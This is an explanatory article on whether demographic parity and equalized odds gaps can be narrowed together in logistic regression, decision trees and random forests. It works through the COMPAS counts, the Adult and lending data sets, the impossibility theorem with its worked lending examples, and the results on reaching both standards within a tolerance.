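# Whether equalized odds and demographic parity gaps can be reduced together in logistic regression, decision trees and random forests

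## The gaps, the three kinds of model and the data sets

A binary classifier sorts cases into two classes, such as borrowers who will repay and borrowers who will default. Developers train it on past cases with known outcomes, then use it to predict new ones. Lenders and courts use such predictions to make decisions about people, and the predictions often differ between groups such as women and men. Researchers in algorithmic fairness measure the difference in two main ways. Demographic parity compares how often the classifier makes a positive prediction in each group. Equalized odds compares how often it is wrong in each group about people who had the same true outcome. A model that falls short of either standard has a gap, which researchers usually express in percentage points.

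Researchers disagree about whether a single model can narrow both gaps at once. Some have proved that the two standards conflict, others have shown that a model can come close to meeting both, and some experiments suggest that much of the measured gap is noise from training. The kind of model may matter too. Logistic regression, decision trees and random forests are among the most common choices for tabular data, and they make predictions in very different ways.

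Someone refused a loan can complain that the lender approves people from their group less often than others. They can also complain that they would have repaid, and that the lender turns away creditworthy people from their group more often than creditworthy people from other groups. A defendant who may be detained before trial because they were rated a high risk of reoffending can make similar complaints. One correction may answer both complaints if the gaps can shrink together, but otherwise somebody has to choose between them.

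### Measuring the gaps

The best-known dispute over these measures concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014 and looked up who had a new arrest within two years. It treated any score above "low" as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives these counts for Black defendants:

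| | Rated low risk | Rated medium or high risk |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | 990 | 805 |
| New arrest | 532 | 1,369 |

Statisticians call this a confusion table. The positive outcome here is a new arrest, so "positive" carries no approval; in a lending model it might be repayment. Each of the usual measures is a share of some part of the table. Of the 3,696 people in it, 1,901 had a new arrest, which makes a base rate of 51.4%. The score put 2,174 of them at higher risk, a prediction rate of 58.8%. The same arithmetic for the other measures, and for ProPublica's 2,454 white defendants, gives the following (gaps calculated before rounding):

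| Measure | Definition | Black | White | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate, p | Share of the group whose true outcome is positive | 51.4% | 39.4% | 12.1 |
| Prediction rate, q | Share of the group predicted positive | 58.8% | 34.8% | 24.0 |
| True positive rate (TPR) | Among people with a positive outcome, share predicted positive | 72.0% | 52.3% | 19.7 |
| False negative rate (FNR) | Among people with a positive outcome, share predicted negative | 28.0% | 47.7% | 19.7 |
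| False positive rate (FPR) | Among people with a negative outcome, share predicted positive | 44.8% | 23.5% | 21.4 |
| Error rate | Share of the group predicted wrongly | 36.2% | 33.0% | 3.2 |

The demographic parity gap is the difference in prediction rates, here 24 points. Some papers call the prediction rate the selection rate, and the gap the statistical parity difference. The equalized odds gap is the larger of the TPR gap and the FPR gap, here 21.4 points. The definition leaves out the FNR gap because it is always the same size as the TPR gap, since TPR and FNR add up to one within each group. The error gap, the difference in overall error rates, is only 3.2 points. It is small because the mistakes went in opposite directions, with too many Black defendants placed in the higher-risk category and too many white defendants in the low one. A small error gap is therefore poor evidence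 that a model is close to equalized odds.

Conventions vary between papers enough to mislead readers. *Common fairness metrics*, part of the documentation for the open-source software library Fairlearn, takes the larger of the two gaps, as above. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) adds them, so its measure runs from 0 to 2 and would be 0.41 for COMPAS. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023), a large experiment with all three kinds of model, has appendix tables that give false positives and false negatives as shares of the whole group, so the two figures add up to the group's error rate. The FPR as defined here is the false positive figure in those tables divided by the share of the group with a negative outcome.

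Informativeness is TPR minus FPR within a group. It is zero for a classifier that guesses at random and one for a perfect classifier. For COMPAS it was 0.27 among Black defendants and 0.29 among white defendants, so by this measure the score separated future arrestees from everyone else to about the same degree in both groups. The large gaps came from differences in how often people in each group scored above the threshold.

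Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, state both standards as conditions of statistical independence. Write Ŷ for the prediction, Y for the true outcome and A for the protected attribute, meaning the characteristic, such as race or sex, that defines the groups. Demographic parity requires Ŷ to be independent of A:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

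Equalized odds requires Ŷ to be independent of A once Y is known:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1.

Equalized odds requires the groups to have equal true positive rates (the y = 1 case) and equal false positive rates (the y = 0 case). Hardt and colleagues call the y = 1 requirement alone "equal opportunity". *FAIRMETRICS* (Smith, Gao and Gronsbell, 2025) uses the common family names, independence for demographic parity and separation for equalized odds. Predictive parity, from a third family, requires positive predictions to be correct equally often in each group. COMPAS came close to meeting this standard, with 63% of its positive predictions correct for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants.

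A model can meet one of the two conditions without meeting the other, as an invented example shows. A lender's model scores two groups of 100 applicants. In group A, 50 applicants would repay, and in group B, 20 would. The model has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 40 | 16 |
| Would repay, refused | 10 | 4 |
| Would default, approved | 10 | 16 |
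| Would default, refused | 40 | 64 |
| Prediction rate | 50% | 32% |

The equalized odds gap is zero, and a creditworthy applicant has an 80% chance of approval in either group. The error gap is also zero, because the model is wrong about 20 people in each group. But the demographic parity gap is 18 points, because group B contains fewer people who would repay. A short proof shows that this conflict holds generally. Predictive parity also fails, because 40 of the 50 approved applicants in group A would repay, compared with 16 of the 32 in group B.

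### How the three models classify

Cooper and colleagues chose logistic regression, decision trees and random forests for their main experiments because these models are common in fairness research and differ in complexity. Simple models tend to miss real patterns, while flexible ones tend to pick up accidental ones, so the researchers expected the models' errors to come from different sources.

For a loan applicant, for example, logistic regression multiplies income, existing debt and every other feature by its own weight and adds the results to a constant. The function 1 / (1 + e^−z) converts the total, z, into an estimated probability of repayment between 0 and 1. Training picks the weights that make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible. The model predicts "positive" when the probability exceeds a threshold, usually 0.5, which corresponds to z = 0. With two features, the boundary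 between approval and refusal is a straight line, and with more it is a flat surface. An extra thousand dollars of income adds the same amount to z for every applicant, regardless of group or circumstances, unless the developer builds in exceptions by hand. Every weight depends on the whole training set, so replacing a few rows usually moves the boundary only a little.

A decision tree splits the data repeatedly. The training procedure finds the feature and cut-off, such as an income of $40,000, that best separate the two outcomes, and divides the cases there. It then repeats the search within each group, where the best split may involve a different feature. The final groups are called leaves, and a new applicant receives the majority outcome of the leaf they fall into. A tree can therefore represent a rule such as "debt matters only below a certain income", which a plain weighted sum cannot.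 However, trees are unstable, because if a slightly different sample changes the feature used for the first split, everything below that split changes too. Variance is the term for how much a method's predictions change when it is trained on a different sample of the data.

A random forest is designed to keep the flexibility of a single decision tree while reducing its instability. It grows many trees, each on a random resample of the training cases, and chooses each split from a random subset of the features. It then averages the trees' outputs, which cancels some of the accidental mistakes that differ from tree to tree. Cooper and colleagues trace the idea to bagging, an older method that trains many copies of an unstable model on resampled data and takes the majority prediction. Forests still fit their training data very closely. On COMPAS, they found training accuracy in the mid-90s per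 cent for random forests and the low 70s for logistic regression, though the models mostly had similar accuracy on new cases. Because a forest's gaps on its training data would be a poor guide to its gaps on new cases, experiments measure them on a held-out test set.

All three models produce a score as well as a yes-or-no prediction, and raising the threshold for a yes lowers both TPR and FPR. Many corrections therefore give each group its own threshold after training, which is a form of post-processing. This works less well for a single, fully grown decision tree. A tree's score is the share of positive cases in a leaf, and most leaves in a fully grown tree contain only one outcome, so nearly all scores are 0 or 1 and moving the threshold changes almost nothing.

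Hardt and colleagues reject "fairness through unawareness", which withholds the protected attribute from the model, because other features can reveal that attribute. They call these features redundant encodings. Le Quy and colleagues note that US zip codes, for example, can stand in for race. In the Adult census data, a relationship column includes the values "husband" and "wife", which reveal sex. Le Quy and colleagues warn that deleting every correlated feature may drastically reduce the usefulness of the data.

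Groups can also receive positive predictions at different rates even without proxies. If one group has lower incomes and income predicts repayment, any model that uses income will approve that group less often. Cooper and colleagues do not train their models on race or sex, and in most of their data sets the groups' rates still differ.

### The data sets

Most evidence on the two gaps comes from a few public data sets. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveyed more than 500 fairness articles from 2014 to mid-2021 and found Adult in 118 of them, COMPAS in 81 and German Credit in 35. The table lists these three and five others that recur in comparisons of models. The sizes are those of the original files, and experiments often use fewer rows after cleaning.

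| Data set | Size | Positive outcome | Groups | Base rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 7,214 defendants | New arrest within two years | Black / white | 51% / 39% |
| Adult | 48,842 people | Income above $50,000 in 1994 data | Women / men | 11% / 30% |
| German Credit | 1,000 borrowers | Repaid as agreed | Aged 25 or under / older | 58% / 73% |
| Taiwan Credit | 30,000 card holders | Default next month | Women / men | 21% / 24% |
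| Folktables, income task | 1,664,500 people (2018) | Income above $50,000 | Sex; race | 37% overall |
| HMDA mortgages | 3,186,974 home-purchase applications (2019) | Lender approved | Black / white | 77% / 90% |
| Law School | 20,798 students | Passed the bar exam | Race; sex | 89% overall |
| MEPS | Varies by survey year | Heavy use of health care | Race | Depends on the cut-off for heavy use |

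In the example of the two groups, the demographic parity gap came entirely from the difference in base rates. That difference is about 19 points between women and men in Adult, but only about 3 in Taiwan Credit. A model with identical TPR and FPR in both groups would therefore show a sizeable demographic parity gap on Adult and almost none on Taiwan Credit.

Equalized odds also depends on how accurately the data record outcomes, because it compares people with the same recorded outcome. The problem is clearest in COMPAS, where the recorded outcome is re-arrest. Bao, Zhou and colleagues point out in *It's COMPASlicated* that re-arrest differs from reoffending wherever police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others. If innocent Black defendants are arrested more often than innocent white ones, a model can have equal error rates for predicting re-arrest but unequal ones for predicting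 reoffending. The outcome can also be observed only for people whom the courts released. ProPublica itself checked 400 cases and found a mismatch between the person and the criminal record in 3.75% of them.

ProPublica's two-year file also contains a processing error. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, noticed that it left out people screened after 1 April 2014 unless they had reoffended. This kept 998 recidivists who should also have been removed, and inflated the recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error does not affect the FPR, which is calculated only from people who did not reoffend, and Barenstein found that the FNR changed little. It can distort prediction rates, however, because they depend on the proportion of recidivists in the file. As far as this error goes, the equalized odds figures in the older COMPAS literature are therefore more reliable than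 the demographic parity figures.

Adult has a cleaner source, the US Census Bureau's Current Population Survey, but its target, whether a person earns more than $50,000, is awkward. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) showed that in 1994 an income of $50,000 was at the 76th percentile of the population, the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. Nearly all women in the data are negatives, so a model can be accurate on them by almost always predicting low income. A standard logistic regression reached 92.7% accuracy on women, compared with 85% overall. In the same paper, rebuilding the data with cut-offs from $6,000 to $70,000 substantially changed the size of both the demographic parity gap and the TPR gap, so a gap measured on Adult depends partly on the $50,000 cut-off.

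German Credit is the weakest of the three data sets. It covers loans from 1973 to 1975 and only people who received one, and its compilers deliberately oversampled bad credits, so its base rates don't match any real population of applicants. Many papers use it to compare women with men, which it cannot support. A single code covers both single men and women who are not single, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected release. Under the old reading of the codes, 65% of women and 72% of men were good credits, but Cooper and colleagues dropped the ambiguous rows, which left 690, and their tables imply that the remaining women did at least as well as the men. Age is a safer attribute, but the younger group is very small. A test set of 300 would hold about 57 borrowers aged 25 or under, about 24 of them bad credits, and changing the prediction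 for one of those 24 would move the group's FPR by four points.

Ding and colleagues built the Folktables tasks to replace Adult. The tasks use data from the American Community Survey, in which participation is mandatory, and cover income, employment, public health insurance, residential moves and commuting time for every US state and each year from 2014 to 2018. The data sets are large enough that sampling noise is much less of a problem. But some of the tasks are close to unpredictable. When predicting whether someone lived at the same address a year earlier, logistic regression was right 73.7% of the time, compared with 73.6% for a rule that gives everyone the same answer. Such a rule has no gap of either kind, so small gaps are easy to achieve on a task like this. The data are also entirely American, so *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) added other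 sources.

HMDA stands for the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, which requires many US lenders to report each mortgage application with the applicant's race and sex. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending* (2024) cites a regulator's estimate that the lenders who report make about 90% of the country's mortgage loans. A year's file now holds over 10 million records with 99 fields each, according to *Auditing Discriminatory Patterns in Mortgage Lending Through Association Rules and Fair Binning* (2026). Cooper and colleagues used the 821,085 applications from New York and Texas for 2017.

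The weakness of the HMDA data is again the outcome variable. The approval rates in the table come from *Counterfactual Fairness in Mortgage Lending via Matching and Randomization* (2021), which notes that the public data contain neither repayment histories nor credit scores. The "true" outcome is therefore the lender's own past decision. A model with no equalized odds gap on HMDA approves all groups at the same rate among applicants the lenders approved, and does the same among those they denied. If the lenders discriminated, the model can reproduce that discrimination and still show no gap.

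The Law School and MEPS data sets are less central. Law School follows American law students from 1991. Because 89% of them passed the bar exam, its false positive rates are calculated from only about 2,300 people who failed. MEPS, the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, is a US government survey of households' health care, and researchers typically use it to predict who will need a lot of care. A positive prediction in MEPS, unlike one in COMPAS, may bring a benefit, such as a place in a support programme, and the harmful mistake for a patient is a false negative.

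## The case that the two gaps conflict

If two groups have different base rates, no model that does better than chance can bring both gaps to zero. This follows from arithmetic rather than from how a model learns, so it applies equally to logistic regression, decision trees and random forests. More training data does not help, and better predictions make the conflict worse.

### The theorem

A lender's approvals in any group are made up of people who would repay and people who would default. If the group's base rate is p, the lender approves a fraction TPR of the share p who would repay, and a fraction FPR of the share 1 − p who would default. The prediction rate is therefore

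q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR.

Suppose the model meets equalized odds, so that groups 0 and 1 have the same TPR and the same FPR. Subtracting group 1's equation from group 0's gives

q₀ − q₁ = (p₀ − p₁) × TPR − (p₀ − p₁) × FPR = (p₀ − p₁)(TPR − FPR).

Demographic parity requires q₀ = q₁, and hence

(p₀ − p₁)(TPR − FPR) = 0.

One of the two factors must be zero, so either the groups have the same base rate or TPR equals FPR. If TPR equals FPR, the lender approves future defaulters at the same rate as people who would repay, as it would if it chose applicants by lottery or approved everyone.

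In the earlier example of two groups of 100 applicants, the base rates were 50% and 20%, the TPR was 0.8 and the FPR was 0.2. The formula gives 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, which matches the 18-point demographic parity gap found by counting. The lender could close both gaps by tossing a coin for each applicant, but it would then be wrong about 50 people in each group instead of 20. A perfect model would have an informativeness of one, so its demographic parity gap would equal the 30-point difference in base rates.

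The result goes back at least to a 2017 tutorial by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, cited in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019). *Fairness Metrics* (Garg, Villasenor and Foggo, 2020) derives the product formula above and concludes that meeting both standards with unequal base rates is mathematically possible but of little use, since a classifier is meant to have a TPR well above its FPR.

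The proof applies only when there are two possible outcomes. Suppose a lender distinguishes people who repay on time, repay late and default, and approves 90%, 50% and 10% of them in both groups. If one group splits 30/40/30 across these outcomes and the other splits 20/60/20, the lender approves half of each group. Equalized odds and demographic parity then both hold, even though the groups differ and the decisions are informative about repayment. But almost all the tabular benchmarks have a yes-or-no outcome, so this exception rarely helps.

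The theorem also uses the base rates in the data, whatever their origin. The COMPAS data record re-arrest, not all reoffending, so the theorem applies to predictions of re-arrest. It does not show that equal treatment of actual reoffenders conflicts with equal prediction rates.

### Two lines that cross on the diagonal

Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, illustrate the theorem by plotting FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical, so that a model's performance on each group is a single point. A perfect model is in the top left corner, and models that do no better than chance are on the diagonal where TPR equals FPR. Equalized odds holds when both groups are at the same point.

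To add demographic parity to the picture, fix a prediction rate q and solve the equation above for TPR:

TPR = q/p − ((1 − p)/p) × FPR.

For each group, this is a downward-sloping straight line containing every combination of TPR and FPR that produces the prediction rate q. The slope depends on the base rate. In the example, it is −1 for group A and −4 for group B, where four people would default for every one who would repay. If the FPR in group B rises by one percentage point, the TPR must fall by four to keep the number of approvals constant.

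Demographic parity puts each group somewhere on its own line, and equalized odds requires the groups to be at the same point. Because the two lines have different slopes, they cross only once, where TPR and FPR both equal q. They cross there because a lender who approves a share q of both the good and the bad risks approves a share q of any group, whatever its base rate. That point is on the chance diagonal, so a model that satisfies both criteria does no better than chance at telling good risks from bad.

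Closing the demographic parity gap can open an equalized odds gap. Suppose the lender raises group B's approval rate to 50%, to match group A's, while group B's TPR stays at 0.8. It now approves 50 people in group B, of whom only 16 would repay. The other 34 come from the 80 who would default, so group B's FPR is 42.5%, compared with 20% in group A. The demographic parity gap falls from 18 points to zero, but the equalized odds gap rises from zero to 22.5 points.

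A lender that relaxed its standards for group B would also pick up some of the four creditworthy applicants it had been refusing, but this reduces the equalized odds gap very little. The gap ends up between 18.75 and 22.5 points, whichever 18 of the refused applicants the lender adds. The lender also can't reach a 50% approval rate by adding only creditworthy applicants. Even if it approved all 20 of them, along with the 16 bad risks it already accepts, it would approve only 36% of group B.

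Bargh and colleagues use a similar invented example, in which a bank preselects mortgage applications from experienced workers (base rate 33%) and young workers (base rate 10%). The table gives four ways of running the bank's model, with the figure for experienced workers first.

| What the bank equalizes | FPR | TPR | Prediction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, by random selection | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% |
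| TPR and FPR | 30% / 30% | 70% / 70% | 43% / 34% |
| TPR and prediction rate | 10% / 26% | 70% / 70% | 30% / 30% |
| FPR and prediction rate | 30% / 30% | 45% / 80% | 35% / 35% |

An informative model can equalize any two of the three rates (selection rate, TPR and FPR) across groups. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) makes the general point that demographic parity is compatible with equalized odds if the latter is relaxed to equal TPR alone or equal FPR alone. The difference between groups then moves to the unconstrained rate. A lender who cares only about creditworthy applicants may accept this, but the full equalized odds gap still includes that difference.

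The two gaps conflict even when the model ranks both groups equally well. As a model's threshold moves, its TPR and FPR trace out the ROC curve. Bargh and colleagues consider a model with the same ROC curve for both groups. For a given prediction rate, the two sloping lines meet this curve at different points, so the group with the lower base rate gets a more lenient threshold and a higher FPR.

Bargh and colleagues, who work at the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, are mainly concerned with audits that have no data on true outcomes, where auditors can compare prediction rates but not error rates. Guidance from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends comparing prediction rates for profiling systems and does not explicitly mention FPR or FNR. When the groups have different base rates and the predictions are better than chance, the theorem implies that a system that passes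 this test has a different TPR, FPR or both between the groups. A system that fails the test may still have equal error rates, so an auditor needs at least an estimate of the base rates to interpret either result.

Even equalized odds by itself can be impossible to achieve exactly. In *Attainability and Optimality*, Tang and Zhang (2022) proved that deterministic classifiers, which always give the same answer to people with the same features, can meet equalized odds exactly only under restrictive conditions on the data. For example, a small decision tree has only a few leaves, each marked yes or no, so it offers only a few combinations of TPR and FPR in each group, and an exact match between groups would be a coincidence. Tang and Zhang also showed that allowing some randomness in the decisions usually removes this obstacle, but it doesn't resolve the conflict with demographic parity.

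### Models that miss equalized odds

Trained models almost never have exactly equal TPRs and FPRs, so the theorem describes a case that hardly occurs. A more general formula covers every model. Write J for informativeness, TPR − FPR. The prediction rate of a group is then FPR + p × J, and the difference between two groups is

q₀ − q₁ = (FPR₀ − FPR₁) + (p₀J₀ − p₁J₁).

Let p̄ and J̄ be the simple averages of the two groups' base rates and informativeness, counting both groups equally whatever their sizes. Multiplying out the brackets confirms that

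p₀J₀ − p₁J₁ = (p₀ − p₁)J̄ + p̄(J₀ − J₁).

Since J₀ − J₁ is the TPR difference minus the FPR difference, collecting terms gives

q₀ − q₁ = (p₀ − p₁)J̄ + p̄(TPR₀ − TPR₁) + (1 − p̄)(FPR₀ − FPR₁).

The demographic parity gap exactly equals the base-rate gap times average informativeness, plus a weighted average of the TPR and FPR gaps. All the gaps are signed, with the same group first in each subtraction, so the terms can reinforce or offset each other. When the model meets equalized odds, the TPR and FPR gaps are zero and the formula reduces to the theorem.

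The formula also gives a minimum equalized odds gap under demographic parity. When demographic parity holds, the left side is zero, so the weighted average of the TPR and FPR differences must cancel the base-rate part. A weighted average can't be larger than the larger of the two gaps, so the equalized odds gap must be at least the base-rate gap times average informativeness. In the lender's case, raising group B's prediction rate to 50% lowered average informativeness to 0.4875, which makes the base-rate part 0.3 × 0.4875, or 14.6 points. The FPR difference of 22.5 points, with a weight of 0.65, cancels this exactly.

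The size of the conflict therefore varies greatly between data sets. On Adult, where base rates differ by 19 points, a model with an average informativeness of 0.6 would have a demographic parity gap of about 11 points if it met equalized odds, and an equalized odds gap of at least 11 points if it met demographic parity. On Taiwan Credit, the same calculation gives less than 2 points, which is small enough to ignore for many purposes.

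The type of model affects the conflict only through how informative its predictions are. The conflict is larger for a random forest than for a logistic regression on the same data if the forest separates good and bad risks better, and the same size if the two are equally informative. This is awkward for anyone who regards both standards as essential, because the usual remedy for unfair predictions is to collect better features and build a more accurate model. That can reduce errors for everyone, but it also increases the demographic parity gap that remains once error rates are equal across groups.

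### Why the error gap behaves differently

The same steps give a formula for the error gap. A group's error rate is p × FNR + (1 − p) × FPR, which has the same form as the prediction rate with FNR in place of TPR. Writing avg(FNR) and avg(FPR) for the simple averages over the two groups,

error₀ − error₁ = (p₀ − p₁)(avg(FNR) − avg(FPR)) + p̄(FNR₀ − FNR₁) + (1 − p̄)(FPR₀ − FPR₁).

If a model predicts the positive class more readily for one group, that group tends to have both a higher TPR and a higher FPR. These two differences add up in the formula for prediction rates but offset each other in the formula for error rates, because a higher TPR means an FNR that is lower by the same amount.

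For example, suppose both groups have a base rate of 50%. The model has an FPR of 0.4 and an FNR of 0.2 in the first group, and an FPR of 0.2 and an FNR of 0.4 in the second. It misclassifies 30% of each group, so the gap in error rates is zero. But it predicts positive for 60% of the first group and 40% of the second, and the demographic parity gap and the equalized odds gap are both 20 points. COMPAS has much the same pattern.

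When equalized odds holds exactly, the formula reduces to one that Zhao, Coston and colleagues derived, in which the error gap equals the base-rate gap times the difference between FPR and FNR. The error gap is therefore zero when FPR and FNR are equal, as in the lender's original model, where both are 0.2. This means an informative model can satisfy equalized odds and have equal error rates across groups even when base rates differ, whereas it cannot satisfy equalized odds and have equal prediction rates. For models that do not satisfy equalized odds exactly, Zhao and colleagues proved that the error gap is at most the base-rate gap times the sum of FPR and FNR over the whole population, plus twice the equalized odds gap.

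### What demographic parity costs in accuracy

A perfect model satisfies equalized odds, because it makes no errors in any group, but it fails demographic parity whenever base rates differ. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves that if a model predicts positives at the same rate in both groups, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

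The proof begins with a single group. Every false positive adds one to the number of positive predictions, and every false negative takes one away. The prediction rate q can therefore differ from the base rate p by no more than the error rate. The distance between the two base rates is also no longer than a route that goes from p₀ to q₀, then to q₁, then to p₁:

|p₀ − p₁| ≤ |p₀ − q₀| + |q₀ − q₁| + |q₁ − p₁| ≤ error₀ + |q₀ − q₁| + error₁.

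Under exact demographic parity the middle distance is zero, which leaves

error₀ + error₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁|.

If demographic parity holds exactly, at least one group must have an error rate of at least half the base-rate gap. If it holds only approximately, this minimum falls by the size of the remaining demographic parity gap.

In the lending example, the minimum is 30 points. A lender with perfect foresight could reach it by approving all 50 good risks in group A and, in group B, all 20 good risks plus 30 bad ones. It would then make no mistakes in group A and 30 in group B, so the bound cannot be improved in general.

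For ordinary models, though, the bound is often too weak to matter. The lender's original model had an error rate of 20% in each group, and the two rates already add up to 40 points. The bound by itself doesn't show that demographic parity would reduce the accuracy of this lender's model.

Zhao and Gordon illustrated this with an experiment on the Adult dataset. They trained a neural network to predict income, then retrained it against an adversary, a second network that tried to guess each person's sex from the first network's internal representation of the data. The base rates for men and women differed by 19.7 percentage points.

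| Training | Demographic parity gap | Sum of the two error rates | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 18.9 points | 27.5 points | 15.7% |
| Moderate adversary (weight 5) | 3.2 points | 29.5 points | 16.6% |
| Strong adversary (weight 50) | 2.8 points | 36.0 points | 20.1% |

The uncorrected network's errors already added up to more than 19.7 points, the minimum for exact demographic parity. Removing most of the gap raised the overall error rate by less than one percentage point, while the strong adversary raised it by more than four and removed hardly any more of the gap. The results are consistent with Zhao and Gordon's theory, as they say, but the bound cannot explain the larger increase in error under the strong adversary, since the network was well above the bound throughout.

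### The better-known impossibility results

Two other impossibility theorems are more famous because they came out of the argument about COMPAS. Both show a conflict between equalized odds, or something close to it, and standards other than demographic parity. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) notes that results involving demographic parity have played a smaller part in the public debate.

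Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that equalized odds conflicts with predictive parity. Garg and colleagues give a proof. The share of positive predictions that are correct, which predictive parity requires to be equal, is

p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR).

If two groups have the same TPR and FPR, both above zero, the share of positive predictions that are correct is higher in the group with the higher base rate. In the lender's original model, this share was 80% for group A and 50% for group B. The conflict does not arise for a model with no false positives, because all of its positive predictions are correct.

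In a related result from 2016, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that no score can satisfy three conditions at once, except in special cases such as equal base rates or perfect prediction. The first condition is that the score is calibrated within each group, so that among people in either group with a score of 0.7, for example, 70% have a positive outcome. The second is that people with positive outcomes have the same average score in both groups, and the third is the same requirement for people with negative outcomes. These last two conditions are a version of equalized odds for scores.

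The table compares the three conflicts between pairs of standards when base rates differ.

| Standards | When a model can meet both |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity and equalized odds | Its predictions are no better than chance |
| Equalized odds and predictive parity | It makes no false positives, as with a perfect model |
| Demographic parity and predictive parity | The groups' TPRs are in inverse proportion to their base rates |

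Improving a model therefore has opposite effects on the two gaps. A nearly perfect model comes close to meeting both equalized odds and predictive parity, but its demographic parity gap is close to the full difference in base rates. The condition in the last row of the table, from Garg and colleagues, can be severe. With base rates of 50% in group A and 20% in group B, the TPR in group A would have to be 0.4 times the TPR in group B, so the lender could approve no more than 40% of the creditworthy applicants in group A.

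A calibrated score can satisfy demographic parity. Garg and colleagues construct a score with three levels for two groups of 100 people, with base rates of 56% and 51%. People with the same score have the same chance of a positive outcome in either group, and a threshold between the lowest and middle levels selects exactly 60 people from each. Their figures imply an equalized odds gap of 5.6 points. The COMPAS theorems are therefore not enough to show that demographic parity and equalized odds conflict, and the argument has to rest on the product formula.

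### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out an informative model with both gaps at exactly zero when base rates differ. It does not rule out a reduction in both from wherever they happen to start. Suppose the lender had begun with a single threshold for everyone, which produced these results:

| | TPR, A / B | FPR, A / B | Prediction rate, A / B | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
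|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 0.9 / 0.7 | 0.3 / 0.15 | 60% / 26% | 34 points | 20 points |
| Separate thresholds | 0.8 / 0.8 | 0.2 / 0.2 | 50% / 32% | 18 points | 0 points |

The lender shrinks both gaps at once by raising the threshold for group A and lowering it for group B. This is possible because group A, which has the higher base rate, also began with the higher TPR and FPR, so every part of the formula made its prediction rate higher than group B's. In COMPAS, too, the group with the higher base rate starts with the higher TPR and FPR, and the base-rate part accounts for only about 3 points of the 24-point demographic parity gap. Once the lender has closed the equalized odds gap, it can reduce the remaining 18-point demographic parity gap only by reopening the equalized odds gap or making the model less informative. The smallest tolerance that both gaps can meet also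 depends on the base-rate gap and the model's informativeness.

For a model with a different starting point, equalizing the odds may widen the demographic parity gap. Zhao and colleagues proved that when their method achieves equalized odds perfectly, the demographic parity gap is no larger than the base-rate gap. They describe this as preserving demographic parity "for free", but they compare the result with a perfect classifier, not with the model before correction. If the lender had already set both groups' prediction rates to 50%, equalizing their true positive rates at 0.8 and false positive rates at 0.2 would increase the demographic parity gap from zero to 18 points.

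However, the two gaps did fall together when Zhao and colleagues trained neural networks on Adult and COMPAS with several methods that target equalized odds. On Adult, all three of these methods achieved a small equalized odds gap and also reduced the demographic parity gap, although a method aimed directly at demographic parity reduced that gap further. On COMPAS, their main method reduced the error gap as well as the other two gaps. Accuracy fell on both data sets, and the main method lost much more on Adult, where only a quarter of people have high incomes.

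## The case that both gaps can be brought within a tolerance

The theorem only rules out an informative model with both gaps at exactly zero, and few lenders or courts would ask for that. The best-known legal benchmark for selection rates, the four-fifths rule of the US employment regulator (EEOC), allows a tolerance. Under this rule, a selection rate below 80% of the most-favoured group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact. The rule has since become a convention across fairness research, according to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026). Researchers who think people read too much into the impossibility results study how small both gaps can be at the same time, and on many data sets both can be reduced to a few percentage points.

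### Relaxing exact equality

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that practitioners rarely need exact equality and may be satisfied with false positive rates that differ by 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan had shown that approximate versions of their three fairness conditions can hold together only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect, but they had not explored how much room a given margin leaves.

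Bell and colleagues tested two sets of standards. One combined equal FPR, equal FNR and equal accuracy, and the other replaced accuracy with predictive parity. Neither set includes demographic parity, although their example of a school choosing pupils for extra tutoring calls for it alongside equal FNRs. Their results are therefore direct evidence about the COMPAS theorems, but only indirect evidence about the conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds.

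For the set with accuracy they found an exact formula. If the base rates differ by Δ and each gap may be as large as γ, the share of all combinations of FPR and FNR that qualify is

4γ/Δ − 4γ²/Δ².

With a base-rate gap Δ of 20 points and a margin γ of 5 points, this share is 75%. It is so high because the base-rate part of the error gap can be as large as 2γ. Differences between groups of up to γ in FPR and FNR can cancel up to γ of it, and the remaining error gap can be up to γ. A model can therefore qualify if its FPR and FNR differ by no more than 2γ/Δ. An accurate model easily meets this condition because both rates are low.

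Bell and colleagues had no such formula for predictive parity, so they divided every rate into one-percentage-point steps and counted the workable combinations by computer. The count rose from 3,640 with no margin to 199,314 with a margin of 10 points. With a margin of 5 points, workable combinations were common when the base rates differed by less than 20 points, and most common when both were near 50%.

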